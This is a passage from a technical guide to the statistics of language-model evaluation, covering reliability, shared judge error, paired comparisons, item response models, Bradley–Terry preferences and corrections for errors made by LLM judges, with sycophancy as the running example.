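A researcher therefore has to measure the correlation in a small pilot or take it from earlier results on the same test. Qiu found that the results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

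### How reliability grows with more questions

The standard error describes the precision of one model's score. Reliability describes how well a test separates models from one another, and it also grows with the number of questions. If a single question has reliability *r*₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* equally good questions:

reliability = *n r*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*₁)

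We learn almost nothing about how models differ from a single question with a reliability of 0.05. But the average of 20 such questions has a reliability of 0.51, and the average of 100 has a reliability of 0.84. The same formula gave the earlier figure of 0.77 for Newcomb's 21 situations at the summer camp. Plisiecki and colleagues, whose study a later section describes, report 0.55 for single questions and 0.915 for a 35-question average, though the two figures come from different sets of questions.

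To estimate reliability from existing data, researchers often split the answers into two halves, correlate the halves, and use the formula to calculate what the correlation would be at full length. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant text in the prompt changes eight models' results on each question, and it splits repeated runs instead of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lowest correlation between halves for any model was 0.60, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.75 for the full set of runs. Correlations between different models' results were near zero, which sampling noise could not explain with reliabilities this high.

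The formula assumes that new questions are as good as the old ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five judges and notes the equivalent assumption, that each added judge is as reliable as the existing ones and agrees with them as much as they agree with each other. If a question writer runs out of ideas after the first hundred questions, the second hundred will help less than the formula predicts.

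Reliability also depends on how much the things being measured differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that marked answers against checklists with a fixed error rate of 4.72%. The internal consistency of its marks ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. For the same reason, a test with a reliability of 0.84 across 50 very different models may be much less reliable across five similar ones.

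### The floor set by shared error

Now suppose the 2,000 questions describe 2,000 unrelated scenarios, but their errors still correlate at 0.05 because every question uses the same answer format and the same judge. The whole test is then one large cluster, and the effective number of questions is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.05)

The effective sample size is 17 for 100 questions and 19.6 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 1/0.05, or 20. With a total variance of 0.25, the standard error can't fall below √(0.05 × 0.25), or 0.11, which is ten times the 0.011 calculated for independent questions.

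Researchers could not detect the problem from the answers. They would still report a standard error of 0.011, because they calculate it from the scatter between answers, and an error that moves all the answers together adds nothing to the scatter.

A correlation of 0.05 between questions gave a reliability of 0.84 in one calculation and an upper limit of 20 useful questions in the other. The arithmetic is the same, but the correlation has a different cause in each. Adding questions gives a more precise measurement of whatever makes them correlate, whether that is the property of interest or a common error. The Spearman–Brown formula uses only the size of the correlation, so the reliability it gives includes any shared bias.

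For example, suppose models' scores on a question vary for three reasons: the property itself contributes a variance of 0.01, a response bias that differs between models contributes 0.04, and random error contributes 0.95. Any two questions correlate at 0.05, because the property and the bias affect both. The average of 100 questions therefore has a reliability of 0.84, but the property accounts for only 17% of the variation in that average. As questions are added, the reliability approaches 1, but the property's share never exceeds 20%. This is why the one-sided questionnaires in Meyer and colleagues' study looked so reliable. A bias that is equal in all models would be even harder to notice, because it shifts every score without affecting the correlations.

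Zhu found a similar effect in the errors of a real judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, and the internal consistency of its marks was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for error-free marks. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.470. But the judge's errors clustered, with some answers receiving undeserved credit on several points, and this looked like a consistent difference in quality between the answers.

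Shared error from a judge can also limit how well a test ranks models, because judges differ in which models they favour. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this part of the error shrinks with the number of judges but not with the number of questions. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches

(variance between models) / (variance between models + variance of judges' leanings towards particular models)

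The limit depends heavily on which judges a researcher would consider using. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand estimated it at 0.60 from nine judges and at 0.80 after leaving out three that few people would choose today. It also depends on the scoring method, rising to 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of rating them one at a time. These figures come from a single-author paper whose data are available only on request.

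The variance formula extends to any source of error that a researcher can vary. Each source adds its own variance, divided by the number of judges, wordings or questions in the test. Messing used a pilot to estimate these contributions for safety ratings of 141 model responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design at 120 times the original cost would cut it by only about another 5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. Whether to add judges, wordings or questions therefore depends on the test, and researchers can estimate the contributions only of sources that the pilot varied.

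### Comparing two models on the same questions

Researchers often care more about the difference between two models than about either model's score. If both models answer the same questions, researchers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. This paired comparison removes the effect of whatever makes a question hard or easy for both models, along with any error that affects both equally.

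The between-question variance of the differences is

variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both models have a between-question variance of 0.10 and their rates correlate at 0.5 across questions, asking them the same questions reduces the between-question variance of their difference from 0.20 to 0.10. This pairing doesn't reduce the within-question variance, because random variation in one model's runs is independent of the other's. With one run per question, within-question variance adds 0.15 for each model, so pairing reduces the total from 0.50 to 0.40. With ten runs, it reduces the total from 0.23 to 0.13. Repeats are therefore more useful in a paired comparison than in measuring one model.

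*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the variation between runs and between questions across many tests and pairs of models. After pairing, the variation between runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, for example, which has 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or repeats. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

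This is consistent with Messing's finding that repeats waste money. HumanEval has a fixed set of problems, so more data can only come from extra runs, whereas Messing's plan could still add unused questions. Wang's data also come only from tests with correct answers, and the balance between new questions and repeats may be different for preferences or sycophancy.

### Calculating the number of questions in advance

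The same quantities tell a researcher how many questions to write. Let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, Miller gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the differences) / δ²

where the variance of the differences includes both parts, with the within-question part divided by the number of runs. For two models that give way in 60% and 50% of cases, δ is 0.10. With the variances above, the approximate number of questions is:

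| Runs per question | Different questions for each model | Same questions for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 314 |
| 10 | 181 | 102 |

Asking 102 questions ten times each takes 1,020 answers from each model, while asking 314 questions once each takes 314. The first design makes sense only if writing new questions is much harder than repeating existing ones. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

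Miller calculates in an example that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. But the example assumes that the researcher can score probabilities, which removes within-question variance. If the researcher instead scored a single yes-or-no answer to each question, with the within-question variance Miller uses elsewhere in the paper, the same test would need about 3,900 questions.

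Clustered questions raise the requirement further. If the differences correlate within scenarios as strongly as the scores did in the earlier example, the test needs about 1,500 questions instead of 314. This calculation does not include error shared across the whole test.

### When the usual margin of error fails

Most reported margins of error are 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The resulting 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked these intervals on simulated tests with known true scores. The intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often on smaller tests.

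The failure is easiest to see when the rate is near 0% or 100%, as it usually is in tests of rare behaviour. If a model never gives way in 50 questions, its estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it gives way twice, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely, and it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For 0 out of 50 it runs from 0% to 7.1%, and for 2 out of 50 from 1.1% to 13.5%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval, which starts with all rates equally likely and is updated on the answers. The two are nearly the same for 0 out of 50, where the Bayesian interval ends at 7.0%.

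In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues of small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters came close to 95% coverage. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the same distribution that those methods assumed. But with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues accept Miller's approach for tests with thousands of independent questions.

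Even a large set of questions can give an unreliable confidence interval if the questions come from only a few clusters. In Qiu's test with 100 problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is meant to allow for clustering, raised this to 85%. For 40 programming tasks from a single project, the equivalent method never contained the true score, because differences between projects can't be estimated from just one. When the ordinary intervals were widened using a design effect estimated from other data, they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time across the clustered designs.

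### Large tests that separate models poorly

A larger test can be worse than a smaller one if many of its questions do little to distinguish between models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for developers who train small models to decide which data to use for a large one. They defined a test's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), with both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between tests in how often small models ranked 25 training datasets in the same order as larger models did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this.

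Choosing parts of a test by this ratio improved the decisions. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and using only those subjects raised the agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also identify badly made questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence.

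Variation between checkpoints is different from the question-sampling noise that Miller describes, and a test can have little of one and a lot of the other. Someone measuring a single finished model can ignore it, but it matters for a claim that a training method makes models more sycophantic, because the result might have been different if training had stopped slightly earlier. Averaging over several checkpoints reduces that uncertainty, but asking the final model more questions doesn't.

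Selecting questions because they separate models is also risky when the target is a preference or a personality trait. Response bias separates models too, so a researcher who keeps only the questions with the widest spread of scores could end up with a short, precise test that mostly measures bias. Keeping forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions balanced before and during selection reduces this risk.

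## Turning answers into a position on a scale

A plain average gives every question the same weight, even if a researcher has picked the questions that best separate models. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) points out that a total score is itself a statistical model with strong assumptions. It assumes that every question contributes equally to the estimate of one property, and that when respondents answer different questions, those questions are interchangeable. Other statistical models relax these assumptions. They give each language model a position on a scale, usually written θ, and describe how the answers to each question depend on that position.

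### When a plain average is good enough

A plain average is the right estimate when the target is an average. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often users will talk a model out of a correct answer, and the questions are a fair sample of what users ask. The rate in the sample then estimates the rate in use. If the researcher gave extra weight to the questions that separate models best, the result would no longer estimate that rate.

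An average is misleading when models answer different questions, since one model may have had an easier set. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that plain averages could be badly wrong when many answers were missing and the questions varied widely in difficulty, and that each problem made the other worse. The paper does not yet confirm this on real data.

### The two-parameter item response model

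The usual alternative comes from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that models the answer to each question separately. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a positive answer, which in the running example means giving way to the user, as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The position θ describes the language model, and *a* and *b* describe the question. The difficulty *b* is the position at which a model defers half the time. The Canberra question has a very high difficulty because only an extremely deferential model would accept Sydney. The discrimination *a* is how steeply the probability of deferring rises around that point. If *a* is 2, moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it raises the probability from 12% to 88%. If *a* is 0.5, the same move raises it only from 38% to 62%.

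Perrett and Kanopka list three assumptions behind the formula: the probability always rises with θ, a single property drives the answers, and answers to different questions are independent once we know θ. Asking twenty rewordings of one scenario would violate the last assumption.

Researchers start with only a table of answers, so they have to estimate both the positions and the question parameters from it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) holds the question parameters fixed and finds the positions that best explain the answers, then holds the positions fixed and finds the best question parameters, and repeats until the values settle. A question gets a high discrimination if models that score high on the rest of the test nearly always answer it positively and low scorers almost never do. The more common procedure first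 estimates the question parameters, averaging over the positions that respondents might have, and then estimates each position.

Once a researcher has the question parameters, finding the position of a new language model takes one equation. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the model gives way on question *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The best-fitting θ satisfies

Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢPᵢ(θ)

The left side is the observed total, with each question weighted by its discrimination, and the right side is the total expected at position θ. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A model that gives way only on the first question has a position of 0.86, and one that gives way only on the second has a position of −0.86, although both give way on half the questions.

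If all the discriminations are equal and every model answers every question, the weighted total is a multiple of the plain total, so both methods rank the models identically. Even when discriminations differ, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking as long as all models answer the same questions. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because a model's expected total then depends on which questions it received.

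A model that gives way on every question has no finite best position, because a higher θ always fits its answers better. Researchers solve this by adding a prior, an assumption that extreme positions are rare.

### Choosing the next question

The information that a question provides about a model at position θ is

information = *a*²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. At a question's midpoint, where P is 0.5, the information is *a*²/4. A question with discrimination 2 therefore provides 16 times as much information at its midpoint as one with discrimination 0.5. To reach a standard error of 0.25, a researcher would need 16 questions with discrimination 2 or 256 with discrimination 0.5, all with midpoints at the model's position.

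A model three units from the midpoint almost always gives the same answer to the question with discrimination 2, so that question provides only about a quarter as much information as the other one. The best question to ask next therefore depends on where the model seems to be on the scale.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions one at a time, as some computerised school exams do. Every model gets the same first question. After each answer, the program re-estimates θ and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that position. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

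They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six standard tests. They then tried the method on six other models, using between 61 and 94 copies of each saved during training. They measured rank error and fluctuation, both of which are better when lower. Rank error is the distance between the rank predicted from one test and the actual rank on another test of the same ability. Fluctuation is the total movement in the score between successive copies, relative to the score's overall change during training.

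| Questions and scoring | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 | Rank error, 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 100 | Fluctuation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated θ | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated θ | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

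With 100 questions, estimating θ accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. With 500 questions, a plain average of the answers to random questions is less than one rank worse than the full method. Adaptive choice is therefore most useful when only a few questions can be asked.

The method also avoids questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. In sets of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and adaptive selection included 0.01. The program can stop when the standard error is small enough. For one model, reaching that point took around 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

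Similar savings seem possible on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 language models, and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict performance on the full set.

When the target is a personality trait or preference, the program should alternate between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions to limit response bias. Because different models receive different questions, comparisons between them also depend on the fitted difficulties being right.

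### Choices between two options

Some tests ask a model to choose between two outcomes or two statements. The oldest model of such choices is Louis Thurstone's, from 1927. It assumes that the value of each option to the chooser, called its utility, varies from one occasion to the next around a mean, following a normal distribution. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher value on that occasion. If the two values vary independently,

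P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is an option's mean utility, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

Suppose A's mean utility is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The difference between the two values then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Its mean is 0.71 standard deviations above zero, so A has the higher value, and is chosen, with probability 0.76.

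Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, with a single utility *u* for each option:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model is the item response curve with a discrimination of 1 and the rival option's utility in place of the question's difficulty. When two options differ in utility by 1, it gives a probability of 0.73 that the higher-utility option is chosen, while Thurstone's model gives 0.76, because the two models use slightly different units. After rescaling, their predictions are very close. Bradley–Terry is easier to compute, but Thurstone's model lets some options have less stable values than others.

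To fit Bradley–Terry, a program adjusts the utilities until each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This always produces a ranking, even if the choices aren't consistent with one. Suppose a language model compares three options in pairs, 100 times per pair, and picks A over B 73 times and B over C 73 times. The formula then predicts that it will pick A over C about 88 times. If it does so only 50 times, the program still returns three evenly spaced utilities. They predict 58 wins for A over B, 58 for B over C and 65 for A over C, while the actual counts are 73, 73 and 50. Researchers who use Bradley–Terry to estimate a language model's preferences should therefore report how well the utilities predict each pair.

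The matched pairs of personality statements in Okada and colleagues' study require an extended version of Thurstone's model, where the value of a statement is a constant, plus a weight times the trait the statement describes, plus random variation. If "keeps things tidy" and "has a vivid imagination" have equal weights, the choice depends only on the difference between conscientiousness and openness. Raising both traits by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, so a test with only such pairs can't show that one model has more of both.

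Using statements with unequal weights, or pairing a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, makes it possible to estimate the absolute levels of the traits. But statements keyed in opposite directions are harder to match for how flattering they are, so this pairing can weaken the protection against a model choosing whichever statement makes it look better.

### Tendencies with too little and too much

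The two-parameter model assumes that more of the property always makes a positive answer more likely. This suits ability, but for many tendencies, a model can fail by having either too much or too little. For example, a model might be offered a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it has the highest average payoff, $15. A very cautious model will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will take the 1% chance of $500. If the researcher records only whether each model chose correctly, both get the same score.

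Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an interval of positions, from *l* to *u*, within which a model should usually answer correctly. For this question, the interval runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the probability of a correct answer is

P = *A* × σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ))

One σ term falls when the model has too little of the tendency, and the other falls when it has too much. The remaining terms correct the shape of the curve. Without them, a narrow interval would have a low peak, so even a model exactly in the middle would often be expected to fail. If *r* is half the width of the interval, the corrections are

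*a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1

*A* = 1 / σ(*a*′*r*)²

They make the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval and about 0.5 at its ends. With *a* = 1, a model at −1 is certain to answer the lottery question correctly. The probability is 54% for a model at 1, the upper limit, and 17% for a model at 2. If the upper limit moves to infinity, so that no position is too high, the formula becomes the two-parameter model.

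The intervals come from annotation instead of a table of answers. GPT-4.1 reads each question alongside a rubric, which describes seven levels of the tendency from −3 to +3 with examples, and returns the interval's two limits. That leaves only θ to estimate, and a program finds the value that makes the model's right and wrong answers most probable. A model's position therefore depends on the annotator but not on which other models took the test. If GPT-4.1 consistently misreads a rubric, the mistake is a shared error.

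Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies with about 250 questions each: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They used system prompts to ask twelve language models for each level of a tendency from −3 to +3. The correlation between the requested level and the estimated position was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, but for seeking company it was that high in only four of the twelve models. These results show that the scale registers strong instructions, but the experiment didn't test whether the estimated positions are accurate for models without instructions.

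One fit failed completely, for OpenAI's o1 when the prompt told it to be extremely reluctant to answer. The model's estimated position was −13.68, with an uncertainty of ±393. Once θ is far below every question's limits, lowering it further barely changes any predicted answer, so −15 and −50 fit the data about equally well.

### Predicting results on held-out tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about tendencies helps predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 reading questions. Half had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model inclined to answer anyway would often fail. For each model, they trained a classifier on 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, both with and without ratings for the tendencies.

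Accuracy here is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where random guessing scores 0.5. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised average accuracy from 0.686 to 0.703 for models prompted to hold back, from 0.673 to 0.689 for neutral prompts, and from 0.670 to 0.689 for models prompted to overreach.

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure a tendency. When the classifiers predicted results on a benchmark missing from their training data, the tendency ratings added 0.019 on average and improved predictions for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

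The gains are small but probably real for new benchmarks. The experiment shows that the annotated intervals contain useful information, but because the ratings describe the questions and not the models, it doesn't directly test whether a model's estimated θ predicts its behaviour on new tasks.

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a battery that extends the rubrics to 28 tendencies, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. It has between 48 and 420 questions for each tendency, but the release doesn't include estimates of any AI system's position. Each question is meant to detect either too little or too much of a tendency, so an estimate needs questions of both kinds.

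The annotations are least certain near the middle of the scale. The second model recovered the intended interval exactly for about 8% of the questions whose interval ended at 0, compared with 53–60% of those whose interval ended at −2 or +2. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' study, 42 of the 48 estimates for models without a system prompt were between −1 and 1. The limits near 0 therefore matter most for ordinary models, and a researcher should check those by hand first.

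### Too few language models to fit on

Estimating a question's difficulty and discrimination from answers takes many respondents, and there are far fewer language models than students. Psychologists also developed the standard methods for human testing, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI test data often depart from those conditions.

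In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the question parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Running the same models again makes their answers less noisy but adds no new respondents, so it doesn't help in the same way. Several versions of one base model are also likely to help less than the same number of unrelated models.

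Recording answer probabilities can partly make up for a shortage of models. The simulations started with 100 models that gave yes-or-no answers. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities made the estimates of the question parameters slightly more precise than adding another 100 with yes-or-no answers. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the researchers had to assume.

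Estimates of discrimination are particularly unreliable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used question parameters from one language to select a shorter test in another. On MMLU, the shorter test's fidelity, measured as a correlation, was 0.877 when the selection used a simpler model that has only difficulties. It fell to 0.777 when the selection used both difficulty and discrimination from the two-parameter model. The same change did not lower fidelity on MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems. With data from only a few dozen language models, it's usually safer to assume that all questions have the same discrimination.

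### More than one property in the data

Discrimination measures how sharply answers change with whatever the questions have most in common, which may not be the property the test is meant to measure. If models differ mostly in their tendency to agree, as in Meyer and colleagues' data, θ will mostly measure that tendency. The questions with the highest discriminations will then be the most sensitive to this bias, so giving them more weight will make the estimate worse than a plain average of balanced questions.

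A test with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questions allows a researcher to add the bias to the statistical model. If β is a model's tendency to agree and *c* is how strongly the question is affected by it, the formula becomes

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(±*a*θ + *c*β − *d*)))

with a plus sign for forward-keyed questions and a minus sign for reverse-keyed ones. The constant *d* sets how hard the statement is to agree with.

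Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that explain the correlations between questions, so it can show whether one property is enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends it for distinguishing the intended ability from the effects of formatting, an uneven mix of answer labels, or test questions that leaked into training data. This requires developers to publish each model's answers to individual questions, since total scores contain no information about these correlations.

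Takayama and Shimizu ran related checks on MMLU. In high school psychology, the strongest common component explained 64% of the variation and was nearly 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, it explained 26% and was 1.7 times as large as the next. A single position therefore summarizes a model's results reasonably well in psychology, but much less well in algebra. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, so they contributed nothing to the estimated position.

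A dominant component could still be a response bias rather than the intended property.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

The item response formula depends only on *a*(θ − *b*). Adding 5 to every position and every difficulty leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every discrimination. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore not identified, meaning that the answers can't determine them. Researchers set them by convention, often by giving a reference group of models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

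On such a scale, a sycophancy score of 0 means average for the group, which could still be very sycophantic. A model at 2 is not twice as sycophantic as a model at 1. Positions from two separate fits can be compared only if the fits share questions or models that link the scales. Utilities from Bradley–Terry have no natural zero either, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a utility of 0 doesn't mean that a model is indifferent to an outcome.

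The rubrics of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define zero in words, but the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. A researcher can make any of these scales easier to interpret by converting θ back into a rate, such as how often a model at that position would give in on a stated set of questions.

### Question parameters that change with new models

Difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models responds to a question, so they may not hold for later models. Hofmann and colleagues note that all questions that none of the original models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these questions, and the program then has no information about which are harder. They recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

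*RIDE* (2025) offers some evidence that difficulty is stable. It fitted 2,000 questions to the answers of 35 models, then added models and fitted the questions again. The order of difficulty barely changed. When it added two weaker models, the rank correlation between the old and new orders rounded to 1.00. But 35 of the 37 models in that second fit were also in the first, so the two orders were almost bound to be similar. A better test would fit the questions separately to old and new models and compare the parameters.

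The way researchers record answers can also change a model's estimated ability. Takayama and Shimizu had results for 22 models from two public leaderboards. One recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was correct. Estimated abilities tended to be higher on the second. When Takayama and Shimizu scored the first leaderboard by whether the model's most likely answer was correct, average accuracy on the two leaderboards was much closer. An unchanged model could therefore have appeared to improve if its results were taken from the second leaderboard instead of the first.

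A researcher can separate a change in the models from a change in the scale by keeping some of the original models in every new round of testing and asking them the same questions under the same conditions. If those models' versions and settings haven't changed, any shift in their positions comes from the measurement.

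## Scoring when correct answers exist but are expensive

Item response models assume that someone has scored each answer correctly. That is expensive for conversations like the earlier dispute over a forty-page contract, which only a lawyer can score. Suppose a researcher has thousands of such conversations and wants to know how often the model wrongly gave way. A second language model can judge 10,000 of them cheaply but makes mistakes, and a lawyer has time for only 200. Several methods use the lawyer's 200 scores, the checked sample, to estimate the judge's errors and remove them from the average. (Judging with no checked sample at all takes stronger assumptions, which the next section covers.)

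### Correcting for known error rates

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report a rate of

p = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

A judge that is right 70% of the time on both positive and negative cases will measure a true rate of 60% as 54%, and a true rate of 50% as 50%. A ten-point difference between two models therefore shrinks to four points, and judging more answers won't correct this.

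Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Here the denominator is 0.4, so 54% becomes (0.54 − 0.30)/0.4, or 60%, and 50% stays at 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models acting as judges.

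Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the standard error by 2.5. With 1,000 judged answers, it rises from 0.016 to 0.039, the same as with about 155 correctly scored answers.

That calculation treats the judge's error rates as known, but they have to come from the checked sample. If *N* is the number of judged answers, and the checked sample contains *m*₁ real cases and *m*₀ others, the full variance is approximately

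[p(1 − p)/*N* + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)²

With 10,000 judged answers and known error rates, the standard error would be 0.012. Estimating the error rates from 120 real cases and 80 others raises it to 0.082. The lawyer's 200 scores alone have a standard error of 0.035, so the researcher would do better to discard the judge's scores. More generally, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply.

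A better judge makes the method usable. If the judge is 90% accurate on both kinds of case, the standard error is 0.027. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing how many cases of each kind to check. By the formula above, more checks should go to whichever kind is more common or the judge gets wrong more often.

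### Adding the average correction

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the lawyer's scores only to learn about the judge, although they are also direct evidence about the model. Prediction-powered inference uses them for both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method for combining a small set of measurements with many machine predictions, without any assumption about how the machine makes them. For a judge and a lawyer, the estimate is

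judge's average over all the judged answers + average of (lawyer's score − judge's score) in the checked sample

Suppose the judge flags 54% of the 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, the judge flags 53% and the lawyer flags 60%. The average correction is therefore 7 points, and adding it to 54% gives an estimate of 61%. This works without knowing what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, because the random sample shows their combined effect on average.

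The variance of this estimate has two parts:

(variance of the judge's scores)/*N* + (variance of lawyer minus judge)/*n*

where *n* is the size of the checked sample. With 10,000 judged answers the first part is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and the lawyer disagree. If the true rate is 60%, the lawyer's scores have a variance of 0.24. For a judge with 90% accuracy, the differences have a variance of only 0.10, and the standard error falls from 0.035 to 0.023. For a judge with 70% accuracy, the differences have a variance of 0.30, which is more than the lawyer's scores had to begin with, and the standard error rises to 0.039.

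A later version, PPI++, prevents this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses, the estimate is

lawyer's average + λ × (judge's average over all the judged answers − judge's average in the checked sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the judge flagged 54% of all the answers but only 53% of the checked ones, so the checked sample probably contains slightly too few real cases. The weight determines how far to adjust for that. When the judge with 70% accuracy flags an answer, it is a real case 78% of the time, and when it doesn't, 39% of the time. An extra flag should therefore move the estimate by about 39 points instead of 100, which makes the best weight about 0.39. With 10,000 judged and 200 checked answers, a small allowance for noise in the judge's overall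 average brings it to 0.38:

best λ = (covariance of lawyer and judge) / (variance of judge × (1 + *n*/*N*))

The estimate in the example is then 60.4%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and that with a suitable weight it never does worse than an estimate from the checked sample alone. In practice, researchers choose the weight from the same data, which adds a small bias and can slightly reduce precision when the checked sample is small.

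The standard errors for a true rate of 60%, with 10,000 judged and 200 checked answers, are:

| Method | 90% accurate judge | 70% accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checked sample alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.027 | 0.082 |
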